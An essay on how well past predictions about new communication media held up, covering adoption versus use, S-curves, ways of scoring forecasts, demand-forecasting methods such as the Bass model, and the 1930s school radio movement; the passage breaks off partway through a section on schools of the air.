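# The track record of confident predictions about media and communication technologies

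## What a prediction about a new medium claims, and how to score it

Companies, journalists, officials and researchers often make predictions about new communication media. They have done so for radio lessons in schools, videotex (an early online service that sent pages of text over telephone lines), interactive television, news in virtual reality and chatbots. Some of what they predicted happened, but much of it did not. A few media that experts had dismissed, including the mobile phone, ended up almost everywhere. People now make equally confident predictions about artificial intelligence, so it is useful to know how far the record of earlier predictions can help us decide which of the new ones to believe.

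After more than three decades of research on new media, Carey and Elton (2010), in *When Media Are New*, called gross errors in demand forecasts "overwhelmingly the rule rather than the exception". But someone who disbelieved every prediction would have been wrong about the mobile phone and the Web. Most predictions have several parts, so learning more from the record requires looking at which part went wrong.

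A *prediction* is any statement about what will happen to a technology, with or without a number. A *forecast* is a prediction that gives a quantity and a date. The *horizon* is the time between making a prediction and the date it refers to. For example, Carey and Elton report that a telecommunications consultancy forecast in 1995 that 50 to 60 percent of American households would have "screen phones", telephones with a display for reading online information, by 2005. This forecast had a ten-year horizon, and the actual share in 2005 was zero.

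### Four claims in a chain

One Laptop per Child supplied laptops to schoolchildren in poorer countries in the hope that they would do better at school. Anyone who predicts this is making four claims: that the laptop will work at a price the buyer can afford, that schools or families will get it, that teachers and children will keep using it, and that this use will change something, in this case how much the children learn.

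People often confuse the last three claims. *Adoption* is getting a technology, whether by buying it, subscribing to it or being given it. *Use* is how often, and for what, people turn to it once they have it. *Impact* is the change that use brings about, for instance in learning, news audiences, productivity or jobs. Each claim depends on the one before it. For example, a laptop that nobody uses cannot improve learning. If each of the four claims is 80 percent likely given that the previous one holds, the probability that all four hold is only about 41 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

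A forecast can be right that people will get a new device and learn to use it, but wrong about the benefits that are supposed to follow. *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the laptop programme in 531 rural primary schools in Peru, using a randomised design and ten years of administrative records. The programme supplied the machines, and the children became better at using computers. But their cognitive skills did not improve, and their teachers made limited use of the laptops in class. The study found no significant effect on academic performance, finishing school or enrolling at university. If anything, pupils in the laptop schools moved up through the grades a little more slowly.

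Other media failed earlier in the chain, and Carey and Elton give examples for each point. The Highway HiFi, a record player for cars sold in the 1950s, failed as a technology because it skipped whenever the car hit a bump. Satellite telephones worked, but few people adopted them. In 1998, Wall Street analysts agreed on a forecast of 30 million subscribers by 2006, but the actual number was about half a million, because ordinary mobile networks had meanwhile reached most of the customers the satellite companies were hoping for. Citizens band radio, a two-way radio for cars and homes, was widely adopted but failed on continued use. It grew from about 200,000 users in the early 1970s to 10 million in 1976, then fell to around one million by the early 1980s.

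A forecaster can also get close to the right number for the wrong reason. Carey and Elton compare six forecasts from the late 1980s of how many American households would own high-definition television sets. Two were far too high and one was slightly low. Presumably all six forecasters thought people would buy the sets to watch high-definition television. But in 2003, when 9 percent of households had a capable set, most owners were using it to watch DVDs, because cable and satellite companies did not yet carry much that took advantage of the better picture. The slightly low forecast was about right on adoption but wrong on use, an error that matters a good deal to a broadcaster paying for new cameras.

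Some firms also buy software that they are slow to use or never use. Fichman and Kemerer (1999), in *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, compared when companies acquired three kinds of programming tool with when they put them to use, and called the difference the assimilation gap. The gap was moderate for two of the tools and very wide for computer-aided software engineering, programs meant to automate parts of software development. They expect such gaps where a product becomes more valuable as others adopt it and where it is hard to learn. They warn that a company that treats sales figures as evidence of use may commit itself to a technology that its peers have bought but not used.

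### The S-shaped curve, takeoff and installed base

The share of households that own a successful device, called its *penetration*, usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. It rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off as fewer likely buyers remain. Forecasters have formulas for this curve, but readers need only its shape to follow the cases.

S-shaped adoption curves vary in both height and speed. In Carey and Elton's figures for the United States, radio eventually reached 99 percent of households, while cable television seems to have levelled off at about two thirds. Radio took nine years to reach half of all homes, colour television seventeen, and the DVD player six. The telephone, introduced in the late 1870s, reached half of homes in 1946. Cable television took more than twenty years to reach 10 percent of households, then roughly three more decades to pass 65 percent.

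Forecasters go wrong in the flat stretch at the start of the S-curve, because a product that will later take off, such as cable television in 1960, looks much like one that will disappear in two years. Promoters of a stagnating product often claim that rapid growth is about to begin, which Carey and Elton call the "phantom S-curve". Subscription television, a film channel that companies broadcast as a scrambled signal, had more than 600,000 American subscribers in 1980 and over 1.3 million two years later. Some analysts projected that it was about to take off. But cable operators were then moving into the big cities with better pictures and many channels instead of one, and subscription television faded away.

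*Takeoff* is the point at which growth sustains itself and withdrawal for lack of demand becomes very unlikely. Rapid growth alone is not enough. Subscription television more than doubled in two years without reaching takeoff, and citizens band radio had 10 million users and then lost nine tenths of them. A British videotex pioneer once asked whether his service would reach takeoff speed before it ran out of runway. For most new media, nobody can tell at that stage.

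Some services have a head start because they can use equipment people already own, called the *installed base*. In 1988 fewer than 10 percent of American homes with a computer had a modem, the part that connects a computer to a telephone line. By early 1997 more than 60 percent did, mostly because manufacturers had begun building modems into nearly every machine. Households that replaced their computers for the usual reasons got a modem they could use for the Web. Adoption is much easier to predict when a service builds on an installed base, but the adoption figure is less informative, because people who received a feature along with something else never decided that they wanted it.

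### What makes a prediction scorable

To score a prediction, a judge needs a quantity, a date and a definition of the thing predicted. In April 2007 Steve Ballmer, then chief executive of Microsoft, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would get "any significant market share". He didn't say what share would be significant, in which market, or by when, though people quote the line as one of the great mistaken predictions. Shortform's summary of Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* uses the line as an example of wording too vague to judge.

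Ballmer did give a number. Elmer-DeWitt (2008), in *Dumb iPhone predictions*, printed the rest of his answer, in which he compared the iPhone with the 1.3 billion phones that get sold and guessed that Apple might get 2 or 3 percent. A personal blog post, regex.info's *Balmer's “There's no chance …”* (2011), set the quotation beside a chart of Apple against Microsoft since he spoke, and noted that Apple had become the second-largest company in America. That comparison doesn't test his prediction, because he had said in the same reply that Apple might make a lot of money. Counting only smartphones doesn't test it either, because his 2 or 3 percent was a share of all phones. He also gave no date, so a critic can choose any later year that suits.

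An example with made-up figures shows the trouble with definitions. Suppose that in 2025 a market-research firm predicts that *by 2030 half of homes will have device X*. In December 2030 a team visits 1,000 random homes.

| What "have" means | Homes that qualify, of 1,000 | Verdict on "half" |
|---|---|---|
| The home owns a stand-alone X | 420 | Miss |
| The home owns a stand-alone X or a television with X built in | 610 | Hit |
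| Somebody in the home used X in the past week | 230 | Miss by a wide margin |

The firm will reasonably favour the 610, because all those homes can do what X does. But 190 of them got X as part of a television they bought, which is evidence about how often people replace televisions. A shop deciding how many stand-alone devices to stock cares about the 420, and a studio making programmes for X cares about the 230. The firm could also count only homes with broadband. If 800 of the homes have it, and all 420 stand-alone devices are in those homes, the firm could claim success because 52.5 percent of broadband homes have one. "By 2030" is also ambiguous, and whether the firm meant January or December matters because a device spreading as fast as the DVD player did gains more than eight percentage points in an average year.

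Real promoters have done much the same. Carey and Elton recount how the North American backers of videotex first insisted that it was different from older online services such as CompuServe, because it had colour, graphics and neatly formatted pages. When few people subscribed, they widened the term to include those older services and could then report a higher count. A forecast can also be ambiguous without anybody intending it. Sony launched its Betamax video recorder in 1975 and lost the market to the rival VHS format, introduced in 1977. An optimistic 1975 forecast for "video recorders" was fairly good if the forecaster meant all formats, but hopeless if they meant only Sony's.

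A definition can also change for good reasons and affect the score just as much. Until October 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses asked firms whether they had used AI in producing goods or services. In November it began asking about use in any business function, and measured adoption rose from about 10 percent to 17 percent. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new wording, which let firms count AI used in marketing, administration and finance. A forecast of 15 percent by the end of 2025 would have looked wrong in October and been right in December, though hardly any firms had changed what they were doing.

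While its wording was unchanged, the same survey produced a forecast that anyone could score. At the start of 2025, around 9 percent of firms said they planned to use AI within six months, and according to the Federal Reserve (2026), the rate at the end of June was in line with that. The firms were describing their own plans over a short period, which is about the easiest kind of forecast to make. Their next forecast has been slightly too high so far. More than 20 percent expected to be using AI in the first half of 2026, but the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports use of between 17 and 20 percent from mid-December to early May.

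Long-range predictions are much harder to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to study how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been, but learned little because the forecasts were often too imprecise to judge. Muehlhauser adds that even when forecasts were precise, the information needed to check them could be hard to find. Few forecasters had said how confident they were, and there was usually no simple baseline method to compare their forecasts with.

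Open Philanthropy, the grant-making foundation that published his article, asks its own staff for predictions that are easier to score. *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes the form they fill in, which records a percentage for confidence, a yes-or-no claim or a numerical range, a date, and later a score of true, false or not assessed. The percentage is useful once there are many predictions. About eight in ten of the claims someone makes at 80 percent should come true, and a person who gets only five in ten right is overconfident, even with a good excuse for each miss.

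### Why no collection of predictions is a fair sample

Most people come across old predictions in lists of funny ones. Caslon Analytics' *forecasting* page has a typical list of "clangers", which it calls fun to pick out "if somewhat unfair". About half of them dismiss something that went on to succeed, such as the telephone, television, the photocopier or the iPod. Such lists make doubters seem nearly always wrong because they leave out the dismissals of things that did flop, which must be very numerous but which nobody finds amusing.

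Several of the popular examples are also false. The Caslon list includes a remark, attributed to President Rutherford Hayes, that nobody would ever want to use a telephone. President Obama repeated it in a speech in March 2012. Jackson, in *Obama's Fake Hayes Quote*, found that a newspaper had reported Hayes's actual reaction in 1877 as "That is wonderful", and that he had a telephone installed in the White House two years later. O'Toole (2012), in *Quote*, traced the joke to a 1939 speech by the president of the Sun Oil Company, who attributed it to Ulysses Grant. By 1982 it was being attributed to Hayes.

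The line about a world market for five computers, supposedly said by IBM's Thomas Watson in 1943, has a similar history. According to IBM's explanation, which Freakonomics quotes from the *Yale Book of Quotations*, the real remark dates from 1953 and concerned a single model. Watson told shareholders that the company had expected five orders for it and received 18. *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (Bott, 2005) reports that Kevin Maney of *USA Today* checked about half a dozen such quotations and found only one to be genuine.

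Business forecasts are selected differently. Companies keep most of the forecasts they commission confidential, and Carey and Elton observe that when a product fails, its managers would rather bury the matter than publish how wrong they were. Companies have thrown out the records of failed services, including the research, and laid off the people who had learned from them. Carey and Elton also know of several studies that sponsors suppressed because the forecasts were too cautious. The forecasts that do become public come mostly from consultancies that sell the same report to many clients and put the headline figure in a press release, because a dramatic figure brings in customers. So the jokes over-represent the doubters while the archives over-represent the enthusiasts, and there is no reason to think the two distortions cancel out.

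Scoring also introduces bias. The futurist Ray Kurzweil counted 127 of his 147 predictions as correct, but outside assessors in *Assessing Kurzweil* judged no more than half of his predictions correct and more than a tenth impossible to decide. Open Philanthropy admits that its staff typically score their own predictions and that those scored so far may not represent the rest.

The best remedy is to choose the sample of predictions before looking at the results. Open Philanthropy describes an exercise in which Richard Albright had eight experts judge a complete list of 100 technology predictions from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so that other people had chosen the candidates, and took those whose predictions were old enough to check. That list still selects for fame, and futurists seldom become famous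 for predicting that a new device will sell modestly and then level off.

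## How demand for a new medium is forecast

Most forecasts of demand for a new medium are made because someone needs a number before they can proceed. A company planning to launch a service must estimate revenue to project its return, and if the service needs a network, it must also decide how much capacity to build. Investors expect a projection in the business plan. Regulators used to ask telephone monopolies for one to check that existing customers would not pay for the new venture. Carey and Elton recall a federal agency that asked in the late 1980s for a forecast, 25 years ahead, of the penetration of all present and future information and entertainment services, by race and income.

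The person who pays for the forecast usually wants the project to go ahead. Elton (1991), in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, asked whether a manager seeking money for a launch was likely to tell superiors that the chance of success was only 40 percent but the rewards justified the risk. Optimism can also help a service succeed. A network for calling other people is useless until others join, so the first customers subscribe only if they expect more to follow. Content suppliers likewise avoid a service they expect to fail. A high forecast helps persuade both groups, which improves the odds of success. Unfortunately, the same forecast then reaches regulators and investors, who want an accurate prediction.

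Elton pointed out that most new services fail at first, while most forecasts predict success. Two decades later, he and Carey still knew of no published forecast that had predicted the failure of a new media product.

### Allowing for failure

Carey and Elton divide a forecast into two questions: when, if ever, the product will take off, and how much people will buy once it has. Their formula combines the answers:

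D(m) = Σₙ p(n) × d(m|n)

D(m) is the expected demand in period m, such as a year. p(n) is the probability that the product takes off in period n, and d(m|n) is the demand in period m if it does. The probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the product never takes off.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a service has a 10 percent chance of taking off in its first year, 20 percent in its second, 10 percent in its third, and a 60 percent chance of never taking off. By year five it would have 500,000 subscribers if it took off in the first year, 300,000 if in the second, 100,000 if in the third, and none if it never did. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives 50,000 + 60,000 + 10,000 = 120,000 subscribers, which is not one of the possible outcomes.

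Carey and Elton describe a forecaster who thinks a product has a 0.8 chance of success and would sell 100 units if it succeeded. The expected figure is 80, which will be 20 units too low if the product succeeds and 80 units too high if it fails. Forecasting 100 would ignore the chance of failure. Over many products, an honest forecaster who uses expected figures will be right on average but will underestimate most of the successes. Carey and Elton doubt that this matters much in practice, because the forecasts are so rough. It does matter to readers, who see a single curve and cannot tell whether the forecaster has allowed for failure.

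Carey and Elton argue that launching a product that will probably fail can be rational if the company can afford the failures, and that waiting for better information may let a competitor in first. They assume that a success earns ten times what a failure loses. If a failure loses $10 million and a success earns $100 million, a company that launches ten products and sees two succeed earns $200 million and loses $80 million. It breaks even if one in eleven succeeds. Carey and Elton admit that this calculation is oversimplified, since there are degrees of success and a company often has to choose among several worthwhile projects. They cite an estimate by the business scholar Clayton Christensen and colleagues that more than 90 percent of the 30,000 new consumer products launched each year fail.

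This is a good defence of the launch, but a company that goes ahead believing it has a 20 percent chance of success should still put 20 percent in its forecast. The same reasoning means that outsiders can't infer much from a large company's investment, because its own staff may think the product will probably fail.

### Asking people, and letting them try it

The most obvious way to estimate demand is to ask people whether they would buy the product. This works fairly well when they know what the product is, as when firms told the Census Bureau about their plans to use AI over the next six months. With a new medium, an interviewer has to describe something the respondent has never seen, and the description covers the benefits better than the annoyances. In early surveys about high-definition television, some people thought they were being asked whether they would like their next set to have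 a good picture, and they said yes. Elton wrote that there was no evidence that opinion surveys had any value in predicting demand for new services. Recent research is less dismissive, but Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*, still list overestimation among the known faults of such surveys.

Showing people a product doesn't necessarily make forecasts of demand more accurate. In the early 1980s, researchers working for several corporate clients gathered people in a theatre and showed them a simulation of home banking and shopping. The audiences loved it, and the researchers forecast that a majority of consumers would readily subscribe. Several large corporations built services based on this forecast, but the public showed very little interest.

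Researchers can also let people use the product for half an hour, which exposes some of its faults. But people use and like a new product more in the first weeks than they do later. This *novelty effect* can last for several weeks, so the remedy is a *field trial*, in which real households or organisations use the service for weeks or months. Elton sets demanding requirements for a useful trial. It must include enough people for users to have someone to call, and it must run until the novelty has gone. The organisers must study the users beforehand and keep enough money to run the service once it is built. The people running the trial need to be committed to its success, so someone else should evaluate it. Even then, users may not rearrange their habits around a service that could vanish when the trial ends. A proper trial can cost millions of dollars and delay a launch by six months or more,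 and many companies won't wait that long.

AT&T ran trials of its Picturephone, a telephone with a small screen and camera. Bell Labs' *The Picture of the Future*, a 1969 special issue of its magazine, described a trial that began that February with 41 sets in Westinghouse's offices in Pittsburgh and New York. It reported that users' acceptance was "enthusiastic". The other evidence came from AT&T's own staff, who had been calling each other between Bell Labs and AT&T headquarters and agreed that the picture added a good deal. Julius Molnar, the laboratory's executive vice president, knew about the novelty effect and said that people's response to something new was hard to predict. He nevertheless predicted that before the end of the century the Picturephone would displace the existing means of communication and save so many trips that people would have less need to live in dense cities.

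According to Carey and Elton, AT&T expected customers to be using a million Picturephones by 1980 and twice as many five years later. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* reports that company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and one million by 1980. Noam (2014), in *Research Demands on Demand Research*, puts the 1980 forecast at 10 million, but the other two accounts agree on one million. Hardly anybody bought a Picturephone, so even the lower forecast was far too high. According to NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone*, AT&T spent $500 million developing it and was surprised by its failure.

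In *Anatomy of a failure*, a review of the market research, Noll concluded that the Picturephone failed because seeing the other person added little to a telephone call and may have made it worse for some users, not because of the technology or the cost. Price can't have helped, since the public Picturephone booths that opened in 1964 charged $16 to $27 for three minutes, but other evidence supports Noll's explanation. Laboratory experiments on business meetings showed that the picture added much less than the promoters of video conferencing assumed, but by then the companies had committed their money and mostly ignored the results. Audio conferencing, a cheaper or simpler substitute, still brought in $380 million in the United States in 1989, compared with $203 million for two-way corporate video.

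The Westinghouse users may well have been sincere, but it is much easier to say whether you like a service than whether you would pay a given amount more for it than for a phone call. Even successful trials were poor predictors of wider adoption. Elton counts a Picturephone trial in the criminal justice system in Phoenix and a two-way cable television service for older people in Reading, Pennsylvania, among the few successes in 25 years. Neither technology spread afterwards, perhaps because the organisers had chosen unusual settings or put in unusual effort.

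Trials and surveys also can't detect problems that have nothing to do with users. Noll has proposed five tests that a new product must pass before anyone forecasts demand: technology, finance, regulation, management and consumers. If the tests are independent and a product has a 90 percent chance of passing each, its chance of passing all five is 59 percent. Direct satellite broadcasting, which sends television from a satellite straight to a dish on the house, failed the finance test. In 1983 the research firm Link Resources forecast that 1.8 million American households would subscribe by 1985. None did, because the service proved too expensive to launch.

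### Experts, market shares and past products

If the public can't say what it will buy, a forecaster can ask experts. In the Delphi method, a coordinator asks each expert separately for a forecast, shows everyone the average and some of the reasons, and invites them to revise. After three to five rounds, the answers have usually converged enough for the coordinator to announce a consensus. The method has some merit because groups tend to be less wrong than individuals, and because the experts can predict that the product will fail, a possibility that several other methods exclude from the start.

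Agreement among experts is not evidence that they are right, and Carey and Elton knew of no evidence that Delphi forecasts of demand for new media had been accurate. Specialists in a technology often have a stake in its growth. It is also unclear who would have counted as an expert on home picture telephones in the 1960s. In the late 1970s, technical experts expected electronic mail to beat the fax machine in offices because it needed far fewer bits to send the same text, but fax caught on faster, presumably because offices found it easier to use. J. Scott Armstrong, who wrote a standard book on long-range forecasting, found that expertise beyond a minimal level was useful for describing the present but nearly useless for forecasting change, and he advised forecasters to "hire the cheapest expert".

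Another approach is to start with an existing market and assume that the new service will take a share of it. The size of the existing market is easy to establish. Carey and Elton again use satellite broadcasting as an example. A forecaster who expected it to take 10 percent of American spending on cable television and videocassettes by 1996 would have arrived at $4 billion. That share looks cautious, but the forecaster has no more reason to choose 10 percent than zero.

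The existing market may also be the wrong one to measure. Forecasters of video conferencing counted business meetings and estimated how many would move to a screen. In the 1970s several European telephone administrations did this carefully, using laboratory experiments to work out which kinds of meeting would suit which medium. They could calculate what people should rationally choose, but had no way to test what people would actually choose. They also counted only meetings that already took place, whereas Elton says that much of the value of video conferencing came from meetings that would otherwise have happened late, without some key person, or not at all. The same mistake can make a forecast too low. For example, a forecaster who assumed that MP3 players would only take a share of the existing market for portable music players would have missed most of their sales.

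Forecasters can also use the growth of earlier products to estimate demand for a new one. Around 1969 Roger Hough, at the Stanford Research Institute, collected the yearly sales of past communication products for NASA. In the United States, sales had always grown by at least 200 percent in the first or second year, or both, before slowing. These figures are a useful check on a wild forecast, but every product on Hough's list had succeeded, so the method can give only an upper limit, as he made clear. Vartanova and colleagues note that researchers still lack data on products that failed and have no agreed rule for choosing which past product to compare with a new one.

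Even a long history of the same product may not be enough for an accurate forecast. Noam describes nine models of American demand for newsprint, all using data from 1970 to 1993. Their forecasts for 2010 ranged from about 11 million to 16.4 million tons. The actual figure was 5.4 million, because readers and advertisers had moved to the internet, which none of the models included.

### The Bass model

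The best-known mathematical method comes from a 1969 article by the marketing scholar Frank Bass, and Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey the large family of models that grew out of it. Bass assumed that people adopt a product for two reasons: some decide for themselves, and others copy those who already have it. The model needs three numbers. The market potential, m, is how many people will ever adopt. The coefficient of innovation, p, measures how readily people adopt on their own, and the coefficient of imitation, q, how strongly existing adopters draw in the rest. If N people have adopted so far, then, in yearly steps:

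new adopters this year = (p + q × N ÷ m) × (m − N)

The first bracket is the chance that a person who has not yet adopted does so this year, which rises as N grows. The second is the number of people still to adopt. Growth therefore speeds up as there are more people to copy, then slows as fewer are left to adopt, which produces the S-shaped curve. Bass wrote the equation in continuous time, as dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F), where F is the fraction of the market that has adopted. That version gives somewhat different yearly numbers.

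In the Bass model, the chance that someone who has not yet adopted a product does so in a given year is p plus q times the share of the market, m, that has already adopted. With m = 1,000, p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, the first year brings 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 adopters. In the second year the chance of adopting is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.03 = 0.0414, and 970 people are left, so about 40 adopt. The third year brings about 53. A product with twice the market, m = 2,000, and with p = 0.015 and q = 0.36 would also gain about 30, 40 and 53 adopters in its first three years.

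| Year | New adopters, m = 1,000 | New adopters, m = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 53 | 53 |
| 4 | 67 | 70 |
| 5 | 83 | 90 |
| 6 | 97 | 113 |
| 7 | 107 | 139 |
| 8 | 110 | 163 |
| 9 | 104 | 183 |
| 10 | 90 | 194 |

After three years, a forecaster has the same sales figures for both products, though one will end up with twice as many adopters as the other. The fourth-year figures, 67 and 70, don't show which, since a price cut or poor Christmas sales could easily explain the difference. The smaller market becomes obvious only in year eight, when its sales stop growing.

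*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) proved that a forecaster without outside information cannot reliably estimate the size of a market from early adoption data, however the curve is fitted. To estimate the size of a market of N people, the forecaster needs to have seen roughly N^(2/3) of them adopt. For a million people that is about 10,000, or 1 percent. When adoption depends mostly on imitation, the first 1 percent takes a long time to arrive. Baek and colleagues showed that the forecaster has to wait at least two-thirds of the time until the yearly number of new adopters peaks, and they found the same pattern in sales of products on Amazon. The other parameters are much easier to learn, so a good independent estimate of the market's size would solve most of the problem, but that size is usually what the client wants to know.

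In a 1990 review of the field with Vijay Mahajan and Eitan Muller, Bass accepted that by the time there are enough sales to estimate the model's parameters reliably, it is too late to use the estimates for forecasting. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) also found that early forecasts were poor. It fitted a Bass curve to home solar panel adoption at an early stage, and the curve's forecasts for later quarters missed by 47 percent on average. The paper's best model, which represented each household's choice between buying now and waiting, missed by 16 percent.

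The original model also assumes that the market potential stays fixed, and that neither price nor rival inventions affect adoption. Later versions include price. But the potential market for personal computers in 1982, when people used them mainly for spreadsheets, was very different from the market after word processing and the Web. Using the model before launch raises another problem, because as long as p is above zero, the curve always climbs to m eventually, so the model can't represent a product that never takes off. It can represent failure only as a tiny market or extremely slow growth, and a forecaster who borrows p and q from a past success has excluded both.

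### Forecasting before anyone has bought the product

*Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) addresses some of these weaknesses by replacing the single curve with a spread of possible ones. It draws many sets of Bass parameters from a range suggested by past products or expert judgement, simulates a path for each, and narrows the range as sales data arrive. This is clearly more honest, because a client can see how widely the forecasts vary. But if the past products were all successes, the simulated paths will also show successful products.

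Vartanova and colleagues use a method that does not need a sales history. In 2022 they asked 678 American adults which of 65 consumer technologies their households owned, and had them rate the ones they knew on qualities such as usefulness, enjoyment and ease of use. They then predicted each technology's ownership from data on the other 64. A model based only on how long a technology had been on the market had an average error of 14.4 percentage points. Adding the public's ratings cut the average error to 12.0 points, and using ratings from two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, cut it to 7.5 and 7.1.

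This study is probably the best evidence so far that a product's qualities can help predict how widely people will own it. It is not yet a forecast, because all 65 technologies were already on sale and the AI models rated them in 2026, when anyone could know which had become common. The researchers looked for signs that this hindsight had affected the ratings and found none, though they couldn't run the check on the 65 technologies themselves. The ratings also did not predict how ownership changed between 2022 and 2025, which is what would most interest an investor. The researchers regard this as an open question because ownership of most of the technologies barely changed in those three years.

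One study published 2027 ownership forecasts for eleven recent products, which can be checked against actual ownership. It made a separate forecast from each AI model's ratings. The 1X Neo, a humanoid robot for the home, gets an ownership share of 1.0 percent with Claude's ratings and 0.4 percent with GPT's. An ultrasonic chef's knife gets 5.6 and 7.9 percent. These figures apply to the kind of online survey panel the study used, not to the whole American population.

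Researchers disagree about how far better methods can improve forecasts. Stipp (2003), in *The need for better consumer research to improve new technology forecasts*, argued that practically all the 1990s forecasts about television technology were wrong, but that the forecasters had made identifiable mistakes that others could learn from. Elton thought that nobody could reliably estimate even the chance of success, so governments should let companies build new networks at a scale and speed that left them able to pull back. The results on ownership give Stipp some support, but Elton's view still looks right for predicting whether and when a new product will take off.

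### From report to headline

A research firm can sell the same forecast to many clients. Salon's *Jupiter shoots for the moon* (1999) describes this business at Jupiter Communications, a New York firm that specialised in the consumer internet. Clients paid an average of $29,500 for a series of reports and some consulting. The analysts got much of their information by interviewing internet companies, whose representatives often brought a publicist. Jupiter's founder, Josh Harris, described forecasting as puzzling out the market plus voodoo, and said that "a little black magic doesn't hurt".

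Start-ups quoted research firms' forecasts in their business plans and in the documents they filed before selling shares. If a forecast drew on a company's own optimism, investors could mistake that optimism for independent evidence. Clients could also choose a firm for its forecasts. Jupiter forecast $41 billion of online commerce for 2002, while its rival Forrester forecast $108 billion of American online sales for 2003. A former client told Salon that people used Jupiter if they liked its figures and went elsewhere if they didn't.

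Jupiter's record was mixed. Its chief executive guessed that 60 to 75 percent of its forecasts were right. Its promotional leaflet listed some good ones, including a 1995 forecast of $2.2 billion in online advertising for 1998, against an actual figure of $1.9 billion. The leaflet presumably left out the 1997 forecast that smart cards would account for 10 percent of online transactions by the end of 1998, when they accounted for almost none. A Jupiter vice president denied any interest in inflating markets and said that the most popular reports predicted which markets would fail.

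The firms' forecasts could also be far too low. Elon University quotes a 1999 magazine article by Evan Schwartz, who found that in 1995 Jupiter projected $3.1 billion of online sales to consumers for 1998 and Forrester projected $2.3 billion. The actual figure was more than $13 billion.

Journalists who report such figures usually have only the press release, not the full method or assumptions, and a forecast's meaning can change as it is repeated. Carey and Elton recall a leading expert who predicted in the early 1970s that the cost of long-distance telephony would fall to a tenth by the end of the decade. He meant only the cost of the long-distance lines. People soon applied his prediction to the price of a whole call, which also covered switching and local lines, whose costs weren't falling as fast. The forecast stayed popular for a few years anyway.

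## Radio in schools: having the equipment and using it in lessons

People who buy a telephone or a satellite dish usually intend to use it themselves. In a school, boards, parents and governments buy the equipment, but teachers decide in each lesson whether to use it. A prediction could therefore be right that schools would buy radios but wrong about how much teachers would use them. In the 1930s, promoters of school radio often failed to distinguish between the two.

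### What the promoters predicted

Ben Darrow founded the Ohio School of the Air, which was broadcasting lessons to classrooms by 1929. In *Radio The Assistant Teacher* (1932), he wrote that world events might come to pupils as "a vibrant and challenging textbook of the air". The phrase closes a chapter on the purposes of educational broadcasting, and Darrow calls it the movement's dominant aim, though quoted alone it sounds like a prediction that textbooks would disappear. The nearest he came to a forecast was a remark, in a passage about what the radio industry hoped to gain from schools, that American schools "may some day be using more than 300,000 radio sets" and over a million loudspeakers. He gave no date, so the remark can't be judged as a prediction.

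Darrow's claims about teaching were more cautious than his claims about equipment. He sorted educators into those who thought radio a fad, those who thought it would revolutionise education, those who didn't care, and those who welcomed it as one more useful tool. He sided with the last group. He argued that a teacher at a microphone can't respond to each class, so radio could not replace the classroom teacher, except perhaps for unusually ambitious pupils who would have educated themselves anyway. But he was sure that school broadcasting "has come to stay".

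Joy Elmer Morgan, who edited the journal of the National Education Association, was much bolder in his introduction to Darrow's book. He reckoned that if radio made schools even five percent more effective, which he called a very conservative estimate, it would be worth $100 million a year. He gave no evidence for the five percent, on which the sum depends.

In *The Future of Radio in American Education*, an address to New Hampshire's teachers that October, Morgan (1932) assumed that every home and classroom in the state would have a receiver within ten years. One excellent teacher, "Miss A", would then teach arithmetic by radio to all 7,000 or so third-grade pupils at once. The broadcast would take perhaps 40 percent of the class period, and the classroom teacher would use the rest to help individual children. The address, as printed in the bulletin Education by Radio (1932), ends with the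 prediction that state-run radio would be "the major educational enterprise in the state" within 10 or 20 years.

Morgan gave quantities and dates, so his prediction can be checked. He was roughly right about homes, since radio was on its way to 99 percent of American households. But no state's radio system had become its main educational enterprise by 1942, or by 1952. He had called the price of the equipment insignificant next to the cost of textbooks, and inferred from this that teachers would spend nearly half of a lesson differently.

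The best-known sentence about school radio came later, from Levenson (1945), director of the Cleveland public schools' station, who wrote in *Teaching through radio* that "the time may come when a portable radio receiver" would be as common in the classroom as the blackboard. *The Computer Delusion*, Oppenheimer's article in *The Atlantic Monthly*, sets this sentence next to Thomas Edison's 1922 prediction that motion pictures would largely replace textbooks "in a few years". Edison made a claim about teaching and gave a rough date, while Levenson wrote about how common a device might become and gave no date, so it is misleading to pair them as if they were equally wrong. Read loosely, Levenson's prediction has come true, because almost any classroom computer or teacher's phone can now play a radio station, though hardly anyone uses one to receive a school broadcast.

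### The doubters

Some people saw the difficulty early. In the mid-1920s a writer in the magazine *Radio Broadcast* wondered how a voice could convey the charts of air pressure and temperature that pupils study in physical geography. By 1938 such doubts had become respectable. *Not in Isolation*, a piece by a *New York Times* writer reprinted in a New Zealand newspaper, contrasted those who had expected radio to replace the blackboard, the textbook and even the teacher with the "saner prophets" who had expected it to be a supplement. The writer argued that radio would not replace the teacher because pupils can reread a page but cannot hear a broadcast again, and because a broadcast moves at one speed for quick and slow children alike.

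The 1938 piece is weak evidence that anyone had forecast well, because it names none of the saner prophets and its writer had sixteen years of broadcasting to look back on. Darrow's book is better evidence, because he put the same view in print in 1932 while trying to promote school radio to the public. The 1938 writer also estimated that tens of thousands of American schools already had radios. By then, there were roughly accurate accounts of both the plentiful equipment and the teachers who treated it as an extra.

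### What schools of the air did

A *school of the air* broadcast programs for classes to hear during lessons. It followed the school year, aimed each series at particular grades, and usually sent teachers a guide in advance. The teacher prepared the class, students listened for 15 to 30 minutes, and a discussion or written work followed.

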